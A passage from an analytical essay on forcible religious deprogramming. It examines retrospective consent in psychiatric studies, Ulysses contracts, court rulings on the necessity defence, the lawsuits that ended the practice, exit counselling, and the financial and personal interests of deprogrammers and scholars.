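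The example also leaves out people who only pretend to be restored. Nearly all of them would say thank you, since they hope it will get them out. If enough of the unrestored people were pretending, thanks would be more common among the unrestored than among the restored, and would be slight evidence against restoration.

### What psychiatric patients say later

Researchers have tested the "thank you" theory on psychiatric patients. *Patients' Revisions of Their Beliefs About the Need for Hospitalization* (1999) is based on interviews with patients from two American hospitals, within two days of admission and again some weeks after discharge. Of 64 patients who had at first said they did not need to be in hospital, 33 (52 per cent) later said that they had needed it. Only 9 of 198 patients (5 per cent) changed their minds in the other direction.

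These figures include people who had entered hospital voluntarily. Among patients who had been admitted by force and had denied needing admission, 61 per cent still denied it afterwards. The patients who felt coerced did not become grateful, and they reported as much coercion at the second interview as at the first, even when they now agreed that they had needed treatment. *Experiences of coercion amongst involuntary mental health care users in KwaZulu-Natal* found a similar gap in South Africa. At discharge, two-thirds of patients recognised that they had needed to be in hospital, but only a little over a third were pleased that they had been admitted. A patient can thus accept that the doctors were right about her illness without approving of how they treated her.

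In the largest study, *Patients’ views of involuntary hospital admission after one and three months*, Priebe, Katsakou and colleagues asked involuntary patients in 11 European countries whether it had been right to admit them. After one month 55 per cent said it had, and after three months 63 per cent did. The three-month share ranged from 46 to 86 per cent across countries, and differences in patients' symptoms, diagnoses and circumstances did not explain the range. Views were most favourable in Slovakia and Germany, where the law protected patients' rights most, and least favourable in England, where it protected them least. With so few countries this could be a coincidence, but it is plausible that people judge force partly by how fairly it was used.

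Patients' later approval also varied with their treatment after admission. *Use of Coercive Measures during Involuntary Psychiatric Admission and Treatment Outcomes* (McLaughlin, Giacco and Priebe, 2016) reanalysed data from ten of the countries. Three months after admission, 57.7 per cent of the patients whom staff had medicated by force approved of having been admitted, against 64.6 per cent of the rest. About one in nine of those interviewed was still in hospital, and so still largely under the control of the people they were judging.

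Approval does not necessarily keep growing, so a study's result can depend on when it ends. At 20 other English hospitals, Priebe and colleagues found that 45 per cent of involuntary patients approved after one month and 50 per cent after three. According to *Psychiatric patients’ attitudes towards being hospitalized*, a Norwegian study that reviews earlier work, the figure in the wider English research was 40 per cent after a year. Many patients dropped out, so the fall may reflect who was left to interview.

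None of these studies shows whether the patients who approved had recovered their judgement. Psychiatrists at the Maudsley Hospital in London examined this in 2006 and 2007 by following 94 patients who had lacked the capacity to decide about treatment when they arrived. Some had come in without compulsion. About a month later, the psychiatrists retested each patient's capacity and then asked whether the doctors had made the right decisions. Of the 35 patients who had regained capacity, 29 (83 per cent) said yes, as did 20 (41 per cent) of the 49 who still lacked capacity but could answer.

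Approval was therefore about twice as common among the patients who had regained capacity, which makes it better evidence than in the invented example. It was still far from conclusive, since two in five of those who approved still lacked capacity. The psychiatrists could discover this only because their test of capacity did not depend on whether the patient agreed with them, and deprogrammers had no such test.

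People may also approve of an intervention that turned out badly. In *Spontaneous intracerebral hemorrhage*, researchers asked patients who had had surgery for bleeding in the brain, or their relatives, whether they would consent to it in retrospect. Respondents approved in all 8 cases where the patient had left hospital in good condition, and in 88 per cent of the 50 cases where the patient had left severely disabled. Their approval is reasonable, because the alternative may have been death, but it is little evidence of how well the operation went.

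The psychiatric figures are probably a best case for the rescuer, because doctors can often diagnose a severe mental illness without judging the patient's religion, and a drug that ends a manic episode is not meant to change what the patient thinks about God. Even so, after three months, more than a third of the European patients did not think that admitting them had been right.

### Consent given in advance

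Dworkin thought that consent given beforehand justified force more securely than consent given afterwards. In the Odyssey, Odysseus knows that the Sirens' song will enchant him, so he has his men tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore any later order to release him. The men are entitled to refuse that order because he foresaw his change of mind. The intervention cannot have produced his consent, since he gave it before anyone tied him up.

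Psychiatric patients can make similar arrangements, called Ulysses contracts or self-binding directives. According to *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*, a patient and a member of the treatment team agree to involuntary admission or treatment in a future crisis, and the patient cannot revoke the agreement during the kind of crisis it covers. Van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues (2023) note in *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* that Dutch law has provided for these directives since 2008.

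*Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of 565 people with the condition, a third of whom had been detained involuntarily. Of the 565, 82 per cent favoured such directives, 12 per cent rejected them and the rest were undecided. Most supporters said that illness distorted their thinking. "It is my well views and opinions that should be acted upon," one wrote. But 40 per cent of those who rejected the directives said that their thinking when unwell was still valid. Fewer than 6 per cent of the people on a charity's mailing list completed the survey, so support among patients in general may differ.

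Advance consent avoids the circularity but does not explain why the earlier self should have authority over the later one. Patients with bipolar disorder have a good answer, because many have been ill and recovered several times and know what they are like in both states. A student who has never joined a religious movement has no such experience. If she authorised her parents to remove her from any faith they disliked, she would be binding herself at 30 to the beliefs she held at 18, even if she had since changed her mind for good reasons.

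She could sensibly agree to something narrower, such as promising her parents that if she ever joins a group and stops calling home, she will spend a day with them away from it and then go wherever she likes. This would address the loss of contact that led many parents to use force, without giving her parents any power over what she decides.

Linda Epstein signed a statement asking the authorities to disregard her later wishes. It was in effect a Ulysses contract, but she signed it in front of her deprogrammers. A religious movement could just as easily have its members sign a declaration that any future renunciation would result from coercion. Neither document would deserve much weight unless the person wrote it while free from the influence of both the movement and the deprogrammers.

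## Necessity: when force was excused and what replaced it

A deprogrammer who could not show that the convert had consented could still admit breaking the law and argue that he had no choice. Courts accept this defence, called necessity or choice of evils, in some emergencies, as when a hiker breaks into a locked cabin to escape a blizzard. It corresponds to the premise that the harm is grave and nothing gentler would prevent it.

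The wording varies from state to state. The version in the Idaho Supreme Court's *State v. Howley* (1996), a deprogramming case, has four parts:

1. There was a specific threat of immediate harm.
2. The defendant did not bring about the circumstances that made the crime necessary.
3. No less offensive alternative would have achieved the same objective.
4. The harm he caused was not out of proportion to the harm he avoided.

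A judge normally decides whether there is enough evidence for a jury to consider the defence. This decision was very important in deprogramming cases, because defendants who were allowed to present the defence could tell the jury whatever they disliked about the group. In 1973 Patrick stood trial for trying to seize Daniel Voll, who suffered a permanent finger injury in the struggle. Christianity Today described lawyers arguing over church doctrine in front of the jury, and both sides submitting the same book about the Jesus movement as evidence.

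### Kathy Crampton and Roberta McElfish

Patrick won his most important victory in December 1974, when Walter McGovern, a federal judge in Seattle, acquitted him of kidnapping Kathy Crampton after a trial without a jury. Her parents had more reason to be afraid than most. According to Kent and Szimhart, they had read that two or three men in her group, Love Israel, had died from breathing toluene, a solvent, during a religious rite. McGovern found that they reasonably believed she was in "existing, imminent danger" and could not get her out themselves. He held that this belief also excused Patrick, because they had hired him. The government appealed to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit (*U.S. v. Patrick*, 1976) but did not dispute that a parent's belief can excuse someone else.

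Crampton's parents were right that the group could be dangerous, but kidnapping and deprogramming her did not protect her from it. She had returned to the group long before the trial, and she later nearly died there after giving birth. The placenta stayed inside her for three days, and when she said she should see a doctor, the leader's wife told her to trust God.

Patrick raised the same defence in the case of Roberta McElfish and lost. According to the California Court of Appeal's opinion in *People v. Patrick* (1981), her family in Maryland decided in 1973, when she was 19, that she had joined a dangerous group called the Thomas Family. They tried to abduct her in 1975 and then lost track of her for four years. In June 1979 her father and a sister visited her in Tucson, Arizona, and she convinced them that she was not in a cult. Back in Maryland, the family concluded that she had fooled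 them and hired Patrick for $7,500.

Patrick advised the woman's family by telephone to grab her from behind, with her hands at her sides, and to finish within ten seconds. In March 1980 they took her out to dinner, then grabbed her and taped her hands and feet. When police caught up with them in Phoenix, her father promised to take her home, and she declined to press charges. The family drove her to California instead. At a restaurant in El Centro she caught hold of two construction workers and told them she was being kidnapped. Her relatives said she was in a cult and under the influence of a drug, but the men insisted on calling the police. She never reached Patrick. At his trial she testified that she was a practising Roman Catholic.

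The trial judge did not let the jury consider necessity, and the jury convicted Patrick of kidnapping. The Christian Science Monitor's *'Deprogrammer' gets jail in abduction from cult* (1980) called this his first felony conviction. He received a year in jail, and his probation terms allowed only voluntary deprogramming.

Justice Wiener, writing for the appeal court, agreed that Patrick had not offered enough evidence of necessity. He found no emergency, because nearly everything the family knew about the group was four or five years old. Patrick argued that the law should not penalise the family for the years spent searching. Wiener answered that a long separation, whoever caused it, may mean the situation has changed. He was also uncomfortable that Patrick had offered evidence only of psychological harm, personality change and unorthodox morality. He accepted that people can suffer psychological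 harm, but doubted that anyone could define it objectively when the supposed victim consents to it.

Wiener also rejected the argument that had worked for Patrick in Seattle. He held that a hired agent must look into the facts and form his own reasonable belief that the crime is necessary. Patrick could not show that he had done anything to find out whether McElfish was in a cult. This requirement is a serious obstacle for anyone paid to deprogram strangers, because most of what he knows about the convert comes from the people paying him.

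### Sympathetic juries

Juries that heard the defence were often lenient. In May 1987 a team seized Britta Adolfsson, a 29-year-old Swede in the Unification Church, on a Denver street. They moved her from place to place for several days until she escaped in Kansas. The trial judge allowed evidence about the church's fund-raising and politics, and about Moon's criminal record. The jury acquitted both defendants, the private detective Dennis Whelan and the deprogrammer Robert Brandyberry.

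The prosecution appealed on the point of law. In the Colorado Court of Appeals' *People v. Brandyberry* (1990), Judge Hume wrote that the jury should not have heard the necessity defence. Adolfsson had been a member for more than six years and was apparently healthy in body and mind. The defendants said they feared she would take part in a mass wedding, but she had already been through a similar ceremony without obvious ill effects. They had not asked a lawyer what else they could do. Hume added that jurors may not use the defence to condone crimes against people with unpopular beliefs.

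The Idaho case began in November 1991, when a man with a pizza box rang LaVerne Collins-Macchio's doorbell in Boise. She was 39 and belonged to the Church Universal and Triumphant, which had built bomb shelters in Montana. As she reached for the pizza, the man pulled her out of the doorway while her children screamed, and he and another man forced her into a van. Her mother had arranged the abduction, fearing that Collins-Macchio would take her four sons to a shelter stocked with guns. Deprogrammers argued with her for days in a hotel room without changing her mind, and after a week they let her go.

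In April 1993 a jury acquitted two of the deprogrammers, Szimhart and Kenneth Paolini. A Montana newspaper reported that the jurors thought the men might have broken the law but had probably needed to. Szimhart (1996) gives a different explanation in *A "Deprogrammer's" Viewpoint*. He and Paolini had told the court that they learned of the abduction only after they arrived, and several jurors told him they would have acquitted the two men without the necessity defence. If so, the verdict is weaker support for the defence than the newspaper report suggests.

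The four abductors agreed to plead guilty and let the Idaho Supreme Court decide whether they could claim necessity, which would determine how serious their crime was. The court ruled that they could not. Collins-Macchio had said only that the family might move to Bozeman some day, and Bozeman was 60 to 90 miles from the church's shelter. The four became felons and each served a week in jail. Nielsen points out in *Cult Deprogramming Verdict* that they had held Collins-Macchio for the same length of time.

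*Cults, Deprogrammers, and the Necessity Defense*, a 1981 law review note, suggested that courts were treating two different defences as one. The first applies when a person reasonably chooses the lesser evil, and the second when a person does wrong but is reacting understandably to terrible pressure. The note concluded that neither would often succeed for parents or deprogrammers, but the distinction may help explain the acquittals. A juror can pity a frightened mother without thinking she was right to have her daughter dragged into a van. It is harder to see why that pity should extend to the people she paid to do it.

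### The Eilers case

The federal district court in Minnesota examined necessity in most detail in William Eilers's suit against his deprogrammers, who included Brandyberry. On 16 August 1982, relatives and hired deprogrammers seized Eilers, 24, and his pregnant wife Sandy, 22, outside a clinic in Winona as they were leaving after her check-up. The couple belonged to the Disciples of the Lord Jesus Christ, an authoritarian fellowship whose leader was known as Brother Rama Behera.

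Eilers was on crutches after a fall. The security men forced him into a van, and four men carried him, struggling, to the top floor of a dormitory-style building with boarded-up windows. They handcuffed him to a bed for at least two days, letting him up only to use the bathroom. He once broke away and ran down the hall, but they caught him. After several days of resistance, he pretended to agree. On Saturday evening, five and a half days after the seizure, they put him in a car to take him to Iowa for more deprogramming. He jumped out and called for help, and local people helped him escape.

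Sandy Eilers stayed with the deprogrammers and never rejoined the group. She later divorced her husband and got sole custody of their son. Her lasting exit followed the use of force, but this doesn't show that force was necessary, because nobody knows whether she would have left after a conversation she was free to end.

The defendants said they had feared that Eilers would kill himself. In a letter that June, he had described demons telling him to commit suicide, though he was recalling an earlier time. His relatives had asked the authorities in his home county in Wisconsin to commit him. A psychiatric social worker interviewed him on 26 July and found no sign that he was a danger to himself or anyone else. The social worker told the family there were no legal grounds to commit him, and the deprogrammers knew this when they seized him.

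Judge MacLaughlin gave no weight to Eilers's pretended consent. Many captives would pretend, he wrote, and Eilers, unlike Susan Peterson, had never been free to leave. He then set out three elements of necessity:

1. The defendants must reasonably have believed that someone was in danger of imminent physical injury.
2. They could confine the person only for as long as it took to get him to the proper authorities.
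3. They had to use the least restrictive means of preventing the harm.

MacLaughlin doubted that Eilers had been in imminent danger, but assumed it for the sake of argument. The necessity defence still failed because the defendants had lawful options. They could have handed him to the police, started civil commitment proceedings or sought professional psychiatric help. A hospital could have held him in an emergency on the written statement of a doctor or psychologist. The defendants held him for five business days without considering any of these options. They also hid him from the police, who they knew were looking for him, and used methods that their own expert witness condemned.

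The time limit in the second element weakens the rescue argument most. Even if Eilers had been about to kill himself, necessity would have excused only driving him to a hospital or police station, not holding him to change his beliefs. MacLaughlin also quoted conditions set in 1977 by Delgado, the most careful legal advocate of deprogramming. These included a court finding that the person was incompetent or under mind control, and a trial of milder measures first. The deprogrammers in Winona had not met Delgado's conditions.

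MacLaughlin decided liability for false imprisonment himself and left the jury only to set the damages. He said he sympathised with the parents and expected the decision to be unpopular.

### How lawsuits ended the practice

Civil suits threatened deprogrammers more than prosecutions did. A convert could sue without persuading a prosecutor to act, and could win without proving the case beyond reasonable doubt. Good motives were no defence to false imprisonment, and some of the groups were willing to pay for lawyers.

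In *Ward v. Connor* (1981), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit gave converts a federal claim as well. Thomas Ward, a 28-year-old member of the Unification Church, said that his parents and others had kidnapped him while he was traveling from Virginia to New York. He sued under an 1871 civil rights law that covers private conspiracies to deprive people of the equal protection of the laws. The trial judge dismissed this claim, partly because the parents had acted out of concern for their son. The appeals court reinstated it, holding that members of a religious group are a protected class and that parents may be moved by hostility to a church as well as by concern for their child.

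The judges relied on the right to travel between states rather than freedom of religion, because the First Amendment restrains governments and not parents. A convert also had to prove the defendants' hostility to the group, a question MacLaughlin left to the jury in Eilers's case.

Jason Scott's lawsuit ended the practice. Scott was 18 and belonged to a Pentecostal church near Seattle that his mother had left. A volunteer contact for the Cult Awareness Network referred her to Rick Ross, who deprogrammed her two younger sons and then agreed to try Scott. In January 1991, Ross's assistants wrestled Scott into a van, handcuffed him and gagged him with duct tape. They held him in a beach house for five days. He pretended to be convinced, then escaped when his captors took him out for a celebratory dinner, and called the police. A criminal jury acquitted Ross, whose lawyer argued that other people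 had restrained Scott.

In September 1995 a federal jury awarded Scott $875,000 in compensation and $4 million in punitive damages. Ross owed most of it, and the network owed $1,087,500, according to The Seattle Times' *Supreme Court Rules Against Anti-Cult Network* (1999). Nobody had alleged that any of the network's four paid employees knew about the abduction, but the courts found that its volunteers routinely referred callers to deprogrammers. Two of three judges upheld the award in the U.S. Court of Appeals' *Scott v. Ross* (1998), and the Supreme Court refused to hear a further appeal the next year.

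By then the network no longer existed. The Cult Awareness Network (1996) said in a press release that it had filed for bankruptcy in October 1995, hoping to reorganise, and was now asking to liquidate. A Scientologist lawyer bought its name, logo and telephone number, so a parent who called the old number would now reach the network's opponents. He told the Los Angeles Times that he was working with people "united in their distaste for CAN" (*Lawyer Buys Rights to Anti-Cult Organization*).

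Scott's lawyer, Kendrick Moxon, was a prominent Scientologist. The Seattle Times' *New Twist In Anti-Cult Saga* (1996) reported that Scott dismissed him in December 1996 and hired a lawyer who had fought the church. Scott settled with Ross for $5,000 and 200 hours of Ross's professional time. Scott's new lawyer warned against reading the settlement as a vindication of Ross's methods. Ross later said that he and Scott were friends, according to The Seattle Times' *Anti-Cult Group Must Pay Award* (1999).

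Melton told Religion News Service (1996) that the case had "virtually brought deprogramming to a halt" because it cut communication between families and deprogrammers. That probably overstates the case's effect slightly, since forcible cases had been dwindling since the start of the decade. Szimhart gave them up after the Idaho prosecution, and Ross wrote that he stopped in May 1995, four months before the verdict. The verdict made it very unlikely that anyone would start again.

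It is less clear that the network deserved to be ruined. Its board had barred officers and staff from taking part in involuntary deprogramming in 1988, and Kent and Szimhart think the volunteer was not acting for the network when she recommended Ross. Families who wanted only information, or a counsellor who would not use force, also lost their best-known source of help.

### Exit counselling

Many deprogrammers had already moved to exit counselling. Kent and Szimhart describe a typical case, which runs roughly as follows:

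1. A relative contacts a counsellor, who asks how the member has changed since joining. If nothing suggests that the group is harming her, the counsellor should go no further.
2. The counsellor studies the group and spends two days or more teaching the family about it. Together they plan how to ask her to a meeting.
3. If she agrees, the team talks with her for perhaps three or four days. The team often includes a former member of the same group. They present her membership as a family problem, show her documents and videos, and discuss doubts she could not raise inside.
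4. She can end the talks whenever she likes and decides for herself whether to leave the group. If she leaves, she may spend one to three weeks at a rehabilitation centre.

The meetings are not always open. In a surprise meeting, the family tells the member about the counsellors shortly before they arrive. In a covert one, a counsellor might meet the member at a party as if by chance and steer the conversation towards her group. She can walk away, but she does not know the real purpose of the conversation, just as Nina did not know the real purpose of the dinner with her hosts.

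Several leading counsellors published a code of ethics in 1996. A counsellor who signs it must warn the family that he will end the consultation at once if anyone restrains the client or stops her from leaving, unless the law has authorised it. He must also refuse to work with colleagues who use unlawful restraint. Oddly, the code does not directly tell him to call the police if he finds a client locked in.

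Exit counselling was cheaper than force, mainly because it needed no guards. A 1993 comparison put the typical cost of exit counselling at $2,000 to $4,000 and of a deprogramming at $10,000 or more. Two evangelical critics claimed that fees above $20,000 were not unusual. In 2002 most counsellors seem to have charged under $1,000 a day, though Szimhart heard of one who wanted $5,000. By then no more than about half a dozen people in North America did the work full time, partly because families could find information about groups online.

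Nobody has measured how well exit counselling works. The evidence consists mostly of practitioners' impressions and a few detailed cases. In one of these cases, Rick Larsen, an Australian, hired Szimhart and a colleague in 1993. His wife Helen had left the family, moved more than 2,000 miles and taken the name Xanthe at the urging of the Extra-Terrestrial Earth Mission. She left the group, and the couple wrote a book about it. Bromley found that deprogrammers had begun to discover that talking without force often worked just as well on Unification Church members. That is useful evidence, but converts who agree to talk for three days are probably readier to leave than those who refuse.

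### Whether anything is left of the necessity claim

Exit counselling undermines the claim that force was necessary even if it does not always work. A rescuer has to show that gentler means had failed or plainly would fail, and the defendants in most of the cases that reached appeal courts could not. Force also has to prevent the harm, but many of the converts in Langone's survey went back to their groups after forced deprogramming.

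A defender's best reply is that counselling needs someone willing to listen. Szimhart says Collins-Macchio's relatives had repeatedly tried to talk her out of her church, until she got a court order to keep them away. If he is right, the Idaho judges seem unfair in writing that the family had tried no alternatives. But her refusal to listen was not a grave harm. If her family left her alone, they could expect her to stay in her church and perhaps move to Montana. If refusing to be persuaded alone made force necessary, a family could use force against any of a relative's firm convictions.

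Imminent danger to life can justify force. In a separate opinion in the Denver case, Judge Dubofsky thought the defence might succeed against a religion that practised human sacrifice, or that physically restrained or assaulted its members. Anyone who could have carried a child out of Jonestown on its last day would have been right to do so, without needing any theory of brainwashing. During Kathy Crampton's three days of illness, someone who forced a way past the leader's wife and drove Crampton to a hospital would also have been right, because they would have been doing what Crampton had asked for.

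A harder case is an adult who wants to die for her faith, like the members of Heaven's Gate. Feinberg's soft paternalism would let a bystander stop her long enough to find out whether her choice was voluntary, and emergency mental health laws allow doctors to hold some people at immediate risk, but neither permits a family to keep her in a motel until she gives up her religion.

The requirement that the danger be imminent can also look too strict. If a group is armed and remote, relatives may have no way in by the time its leaders decide to kill anyone, so they would have to act earlier, on weaker evidence. Some versions of the defence allow for this by treating immediacy as one factor in judging whether the fear was reasonable. But acting on weaker evidence means more false alarms. On 15 March 1990 members of Collins-Macchio's church went down into their Montana shelters to await catastrophe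 and stayed for one night, with children screaming in their bunks and armed guards above. To a worried parent that week, the church would have looked much like Jonestown, an armed group in a remote place led by someone who prophesied disaster.

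## Who decides: the rescuers' errors, interests and widening targets

A rescuer needs good information and no stake in the answer to tell a future Jonestown from a church whose members will spend one night in a shelter and go home. The last premise of the rescue argument is that he has both. But deprogrammers needed no licence or training, and unless they wanted a court order, only the relatives paying them had to agree with them.

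### Politics, love and the Amish

Time's *Religion* page reported in 1980 that most of Ted Patrick's targets had followed groups such as Moon's or the Hare Krishnas, but that he had also worked on a woman whose mother opposed her coming marriage. By 1983 Patrick was saying that Jerry Falwell, a Baptist television preacher, "leads the biggest cult in the nation". Christianity Today reported the remark and expressed alarm that deprogrammers now had customers who objected to ordinary evangelical Christianity. In 1981 someone kidnapped a Soviet Jewish teenager who had become a Christian in Chicago and took him to New York for deprogramming. He later killed himself, though that does not prove the deprogramming was the cause.

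Three cases had even less to do with new religious movements. Susan Wirth was a 35-year-old teacher in San Francisco who campaigned against the death penalty and belonged to a left-wing solidarity committee. In 1980 her parents paid $27,000 for Patrick to change her politics. Wirth said four people pushed her into a van and gagged her, and her captors handcuffed her to a bed for two weeks, threatened her, and denied her food and water. They must have given her some water, or she would not have survived. She decided not to press charges against her parents, and no court tested her account. She kept her politics and spoke out against deprogramming.

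The next year the parents of Stephanie Riethmiller, who lived in Ohio, wanted to end her relationship with another woman. Patrick referred them to other deprogrammers, whom they paid $8,000. Riethmiller said that her captors seized her on the street, held her for seven days and lectured her constantly on the evils of homosexuality, and that she was raped repeatedly. Prosecutors brought charges of assault, abduction and sexual battery, but the trial ended mostly in acquittals. She also sued her parents and the deprogrammers and lost, and no court established that the rapes took place.

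Elma Miller, an Amish woman, had left her husband and joined a more liberal Amish group, whose leader was thinking of allowing telephones and electricity. On 31 October 1990, a group of people took her from her parents' house in Indiana, where she was living. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Deprogrammer Admits Targeting Amish Woman*, her captors moved her between homes in three states for 20 days while Patrick tried to persuade her to return to the stricter church. She escaped from a farmhouse in Illinois and went to the police.

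Prosecutors brought conspiracy charges against Miller's husband, her brother and a couple who owned a restaurant. Patrick admitted to a newspaper that he had taken part. He said that the husband "had a right to take her and talk to her" because they were legally married, and that she had been in imminent danger. A judge set a date for the husband's trial, but the prosecutor later dropped the charges at Miller's request.

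Patrick had spent the 1970s taking young people out of strict communities that kept them apart from modern life, and now he was trying to return a woman to one. His theory of programming gave him no way to decide which of the two Amish churches had programmed her. Like his earlier targets, Wirth, Riethmiller and Miller each had a disapproving relative who could find someone to intervene. Such cases were probably a small share of the total, but Patrick could not have taken them if he had been required to show how a group disabled its members' judgement.

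### The wrong woman

Galen Kelly, a private investigator from New York State, had been fighting a group called the Circle of Friends for 16 years when a mother hired him to get her daughter, Beth Bruckert, out of it. Gray (1994) reports in *Return of the Cult Snatcher* that on 5 May 1992, in Washington, DC, Kelly and three helpers seized Bruckert's roommate, Debra Dobkowski, by mistake. They released her a few hours later.

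Kelly maintained that Dobkowski was a member too, and that she had set him up by getting into his van voluntarily and then claiming that he had kidnapped her. Dobkowski testified that she had no connection with the group. In 1993 a jury convicted Kelly of kidnapping, and the judge sentenced him to seven years and three months.

An appeal court overturned Kelly's conviction after he had served about 16 months. Prosecutors had not given his lawyers evidence from a federal investigation of Dobkowski's activities with the group, according to The Washington Post's *Imprisoned Cult Deprogrammer Gets Chance for a Second Trial* (1994). Gray describes her as the head of the group's Washington branch. The appeal judges thought the record showed overwhelmingly that she had lied at Kelly's trial, and she eventually went to prison for financial crimes. Hall's *U.S. Seeks to Fire Prosecutor in Va. For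 Alleged Misconduct* (1995) reports that the Justice Department tried to dismiss the prosecutor, but according to Moushey's *Hiding the facts* (1998), he successfully appealed against his suspension.

The appeal judges ordered a new trial but did not find Kelly innocent. Three members of his team had already made plea bargains. His low opinion of the group had some basis, since investigators suspected its members of fraud and several who faced charges fled. But he could still be wrong about the woman in front of him. Her identity should have been far easier for him to check than whether her judgement was impaired.

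In December 1992, after Kelly had seized Dobkowski but before he was convicted for it, a jury acquitted him of conspiring to kidnap Lewis du Pont Smith, a wealthy heir who followed the political activist Lyndon LaRouche. The Family Federation's *Galen Kelly Gets CANned*, from a Unification Church periodical, quotes the judge telling Kelly that it was never justified to snatch anybody off the street.

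### Fees and referrals

Deprogrammers had a financial reason to conclude that a convert needed them, because a family told that nothing was wrong would not pay for guards and a motel. Some charged modestly. Kent and Szimhart cite a 1991 magazine profile in which Szimhart's average fee was $300 to $400 a day and at least a quarter of his consultations were free telephone calls. Wirth's parents paid what Szimhart would have earned in about ten weeks at those rates.

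People inside the parents' movement worried about this. *CAN, We Hardly Knew Ye* (Shupe and Darnell, 2000) quotes a 1980 letter from John Sweeney, a former executive director of the Citizens Freedom Foundation. Sweeney wrote that hardly a week passed without a parent complaining that a deprogrammer had overcharged or had not turned up. He wanted an ethical code, but the Foundation's lawyer discouraged him and its board rejected the idea. Kent Vaughn, a board member, tried again in 1984. He had two daughters in The Way and no sympathy for such groups, but he objected to high fees and violence. He recalled that only one colleague supported him, and he resigned before his term ended.

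Sweeney also imagined an accredited centre for deprogramming, so respected that judges would readily send converts there for several weeks and health insurers would pay most of the bill. Such a centre might have driven out incompetent and greedy deprogrammers, but it would also have had a lasting interest in finding that converts needed treatment.

The Foundation's successor, the Cult Awareness Network, told the public that it did not promote forcible deprogramming, but Shupe and Darnell found evidence in its records that it regularly referred enquirers to people who practised forcible deprogramming. In 1988, for example, Rick Ross wrote to Priscilla Coates, who had led the Foundation, that two more cases that year would help him pay for writing a book, and asked if she knew of any. Shupe and Darnell (2024) say in *Kickback Money from Deprogrammers to Anti-Cultists* that deprogrammers gave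 part of their fees to the people who had referred families to them. With the sociologist David Bromley, they estimated that donations connected with referrals made up as much as a third of the network's revenue. If so, the network could not easily have given families disinterested advice.

Coates testified in one lawsuit that involuntary deprogramming did not require force. She answered "You lock the door" when a lawyer asked how to keep a person somewhere against her will without force.

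Shupe and Darnell were hostile to the network. They got access to about 400 boxes of its records after someone bought them from its bankruptcy trustee, and they set out to show that the network was a criminal enterprise. They have also written with Kendrick Moxon, the Scientologist lawyer who won Jason Scott's case against the network. Sweeney's letters are better evidence than their conclusions, because he wrote them at the time and wanted deprogramming to survive. Kent and Szimhart say that the network had no formal role in arranging deprogrammings. Bruckert's mother telephoned the network in the three months before Kelly's mistake, but they point out that an FBI affidavit does not record what anyone discussed. The network had also paid Kelly a monthly stipend, but for preparing a pamphlet about LaRouche.

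### Love, experience and the groups' own interests

Parents rarely stood to gain money, but they had hopes for their children. In 1980 Shupe and Bromley described deprogrammers as agents hired by parents to put their sons and daughters back on career paths the parents considered normal. Kent and Szimhart think this leaves out better motives. Many deprogrammers said that restoring a convert's critical thinking was at least as important, and parents often feared for their children's physical safety.

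Both descriptions can be true of the same father. He may want his daughter to be safe and also want her back at law school, and he may not know which wish makes her look ill to him. Love gives him a strong reason to find out what has happened to her, but it also means that he would find it very painful to learn that she understood her family's way of life and preferred another. The trial judge in Katz treated parental love as a reason to grant the orders and did not consider that it might distort a parent's judgement.

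Former members usually knew more about the group than parents did. Someone who had raised money for the Unification Church knew what its fund-raisers told donors and how it felt to be afraid of leaving. But a former member who blames mind control for her lost years has a stake in that explanation. Each convert who leaves and says the same supports it, while one who listens to all the evidence and calmly goes back casts doubt on it. It is plausible that this stake influenced deprogrammings, but nobody has measured how often.

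Defenders of deprogramming can fairly reply that having an interest does not make someone wrong. Surgeons earn money by operating, and people who have recovered from addiction often make good counsellors. But a surgeon can lose his licence, and his patient can refuse the operation or get a second opinion. Deprogrammers gave converts neither choice, and the Foundation's board had twice declined to create its own check on them.

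The groups also had an interest in keeping their members, who worked for little or nothing and gave them money. In 1983 Victor Paul Wierwille, the leader of The Way, warned his followers about the new voluntary form of exit counselling and called it "mental terrorism". Members could walk away from this counselling, so he was not objecting only to protect them from kidnapping. A convert therefore could not get impartial advice from her group either. This is a good reason to help her meet people outside the group, but not to let her parents decide for her, since they also have an interest in the outcome.

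### The forged manual

Interested parties also supplied much of the evidence. The 1976 deprogramming manual came from a London organisation calling itself POWER, the People's Organised Workshop on Ersatz Religion. The manual was dedicated to Ted Patrick and gave advice on hunger, nudity and sex as if written for working deprogrammers.

Many people believed the manual was genuine. Britain's Guardian ran a worried article. Herbert Richardson, a Toronto theologian then sympathetic to the Unification Church, included the manual in a booklet for the American Civil Liberties Union's conference on deprogramming on 5 February 1977. A month later the ACLU condemned deprogramming. Kent and Szimhart name two academics, Frank Flinn and the Australian psychologist Michael Ross, who treated the manual as genuine in their articles, Ross as late as 1979. The Children of God sent its members a Belgian magazine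 article that mentioned the manual.

Others were suspicious from the start. A Canadian reporter connected the manual with Scientology in 1976, and parents' groups in Australia and New Zealand criticised it. In 1977 the FBI seized files from Scientology's Guardian's Office, the department that dealt with the church's enemies, and these strengthened the evidence for the connection.

Kent and Szimhart are confident the manual was a fake. The sociologist James Beckford thought the documents did not prove that a large movement had run POWER. Mike Heys, whom one newspaper described as an unemployed lorry driver, had presented himself as POWER's head and told a local paper that cults must be destroyed. He had dropped out of public view by the end of 1977. He may have been an agent or simply an extremist, but either way, practising deprogrammers do not seem to have used the manual.

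It is also unclear how much the manual influenced the Civil Liberties Union, which had good reason to condemn the real abductions anyway. The manual's lasting effect was probably to weaken trust in accounts of violence, because defenders of deprogramming could now suggest that even the true ones were enemy propaganda.

### Scholars and their sponsors

Both sides accused academics, who might have refereed the dispute, of bias. During the 1970s and 1980s the Unification Church paid for scholarly conferences, often including travel and hotels. The sociologist Irving Louis Horowitz, who edited *Science, Sin, and Scholarship* (1978), argued that researchers who took the church's money were lending it respectability and weakening their own independence. Researchers who attended replied that they spoke freely there and needed access to the people they studied. Barker, who had insisted on funding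 from outside the church, produced results that were unflattering to its missionaries.

The most damaging episode began in March 1995, when members of the Japanese group Aum Shinrikyo released sarin nerve gas in the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people. In May, J. Gordon Melton and James Lewis, both long-standing critics of deprogramming, travelled to Japan and warned that the police might be persecuting a minority religion. They said they were concerned about civil liberties, which is a proper concern even when the suspect is guilty, as Aum was. But they had let Aum pay for their visit and had badly misjudged the group.

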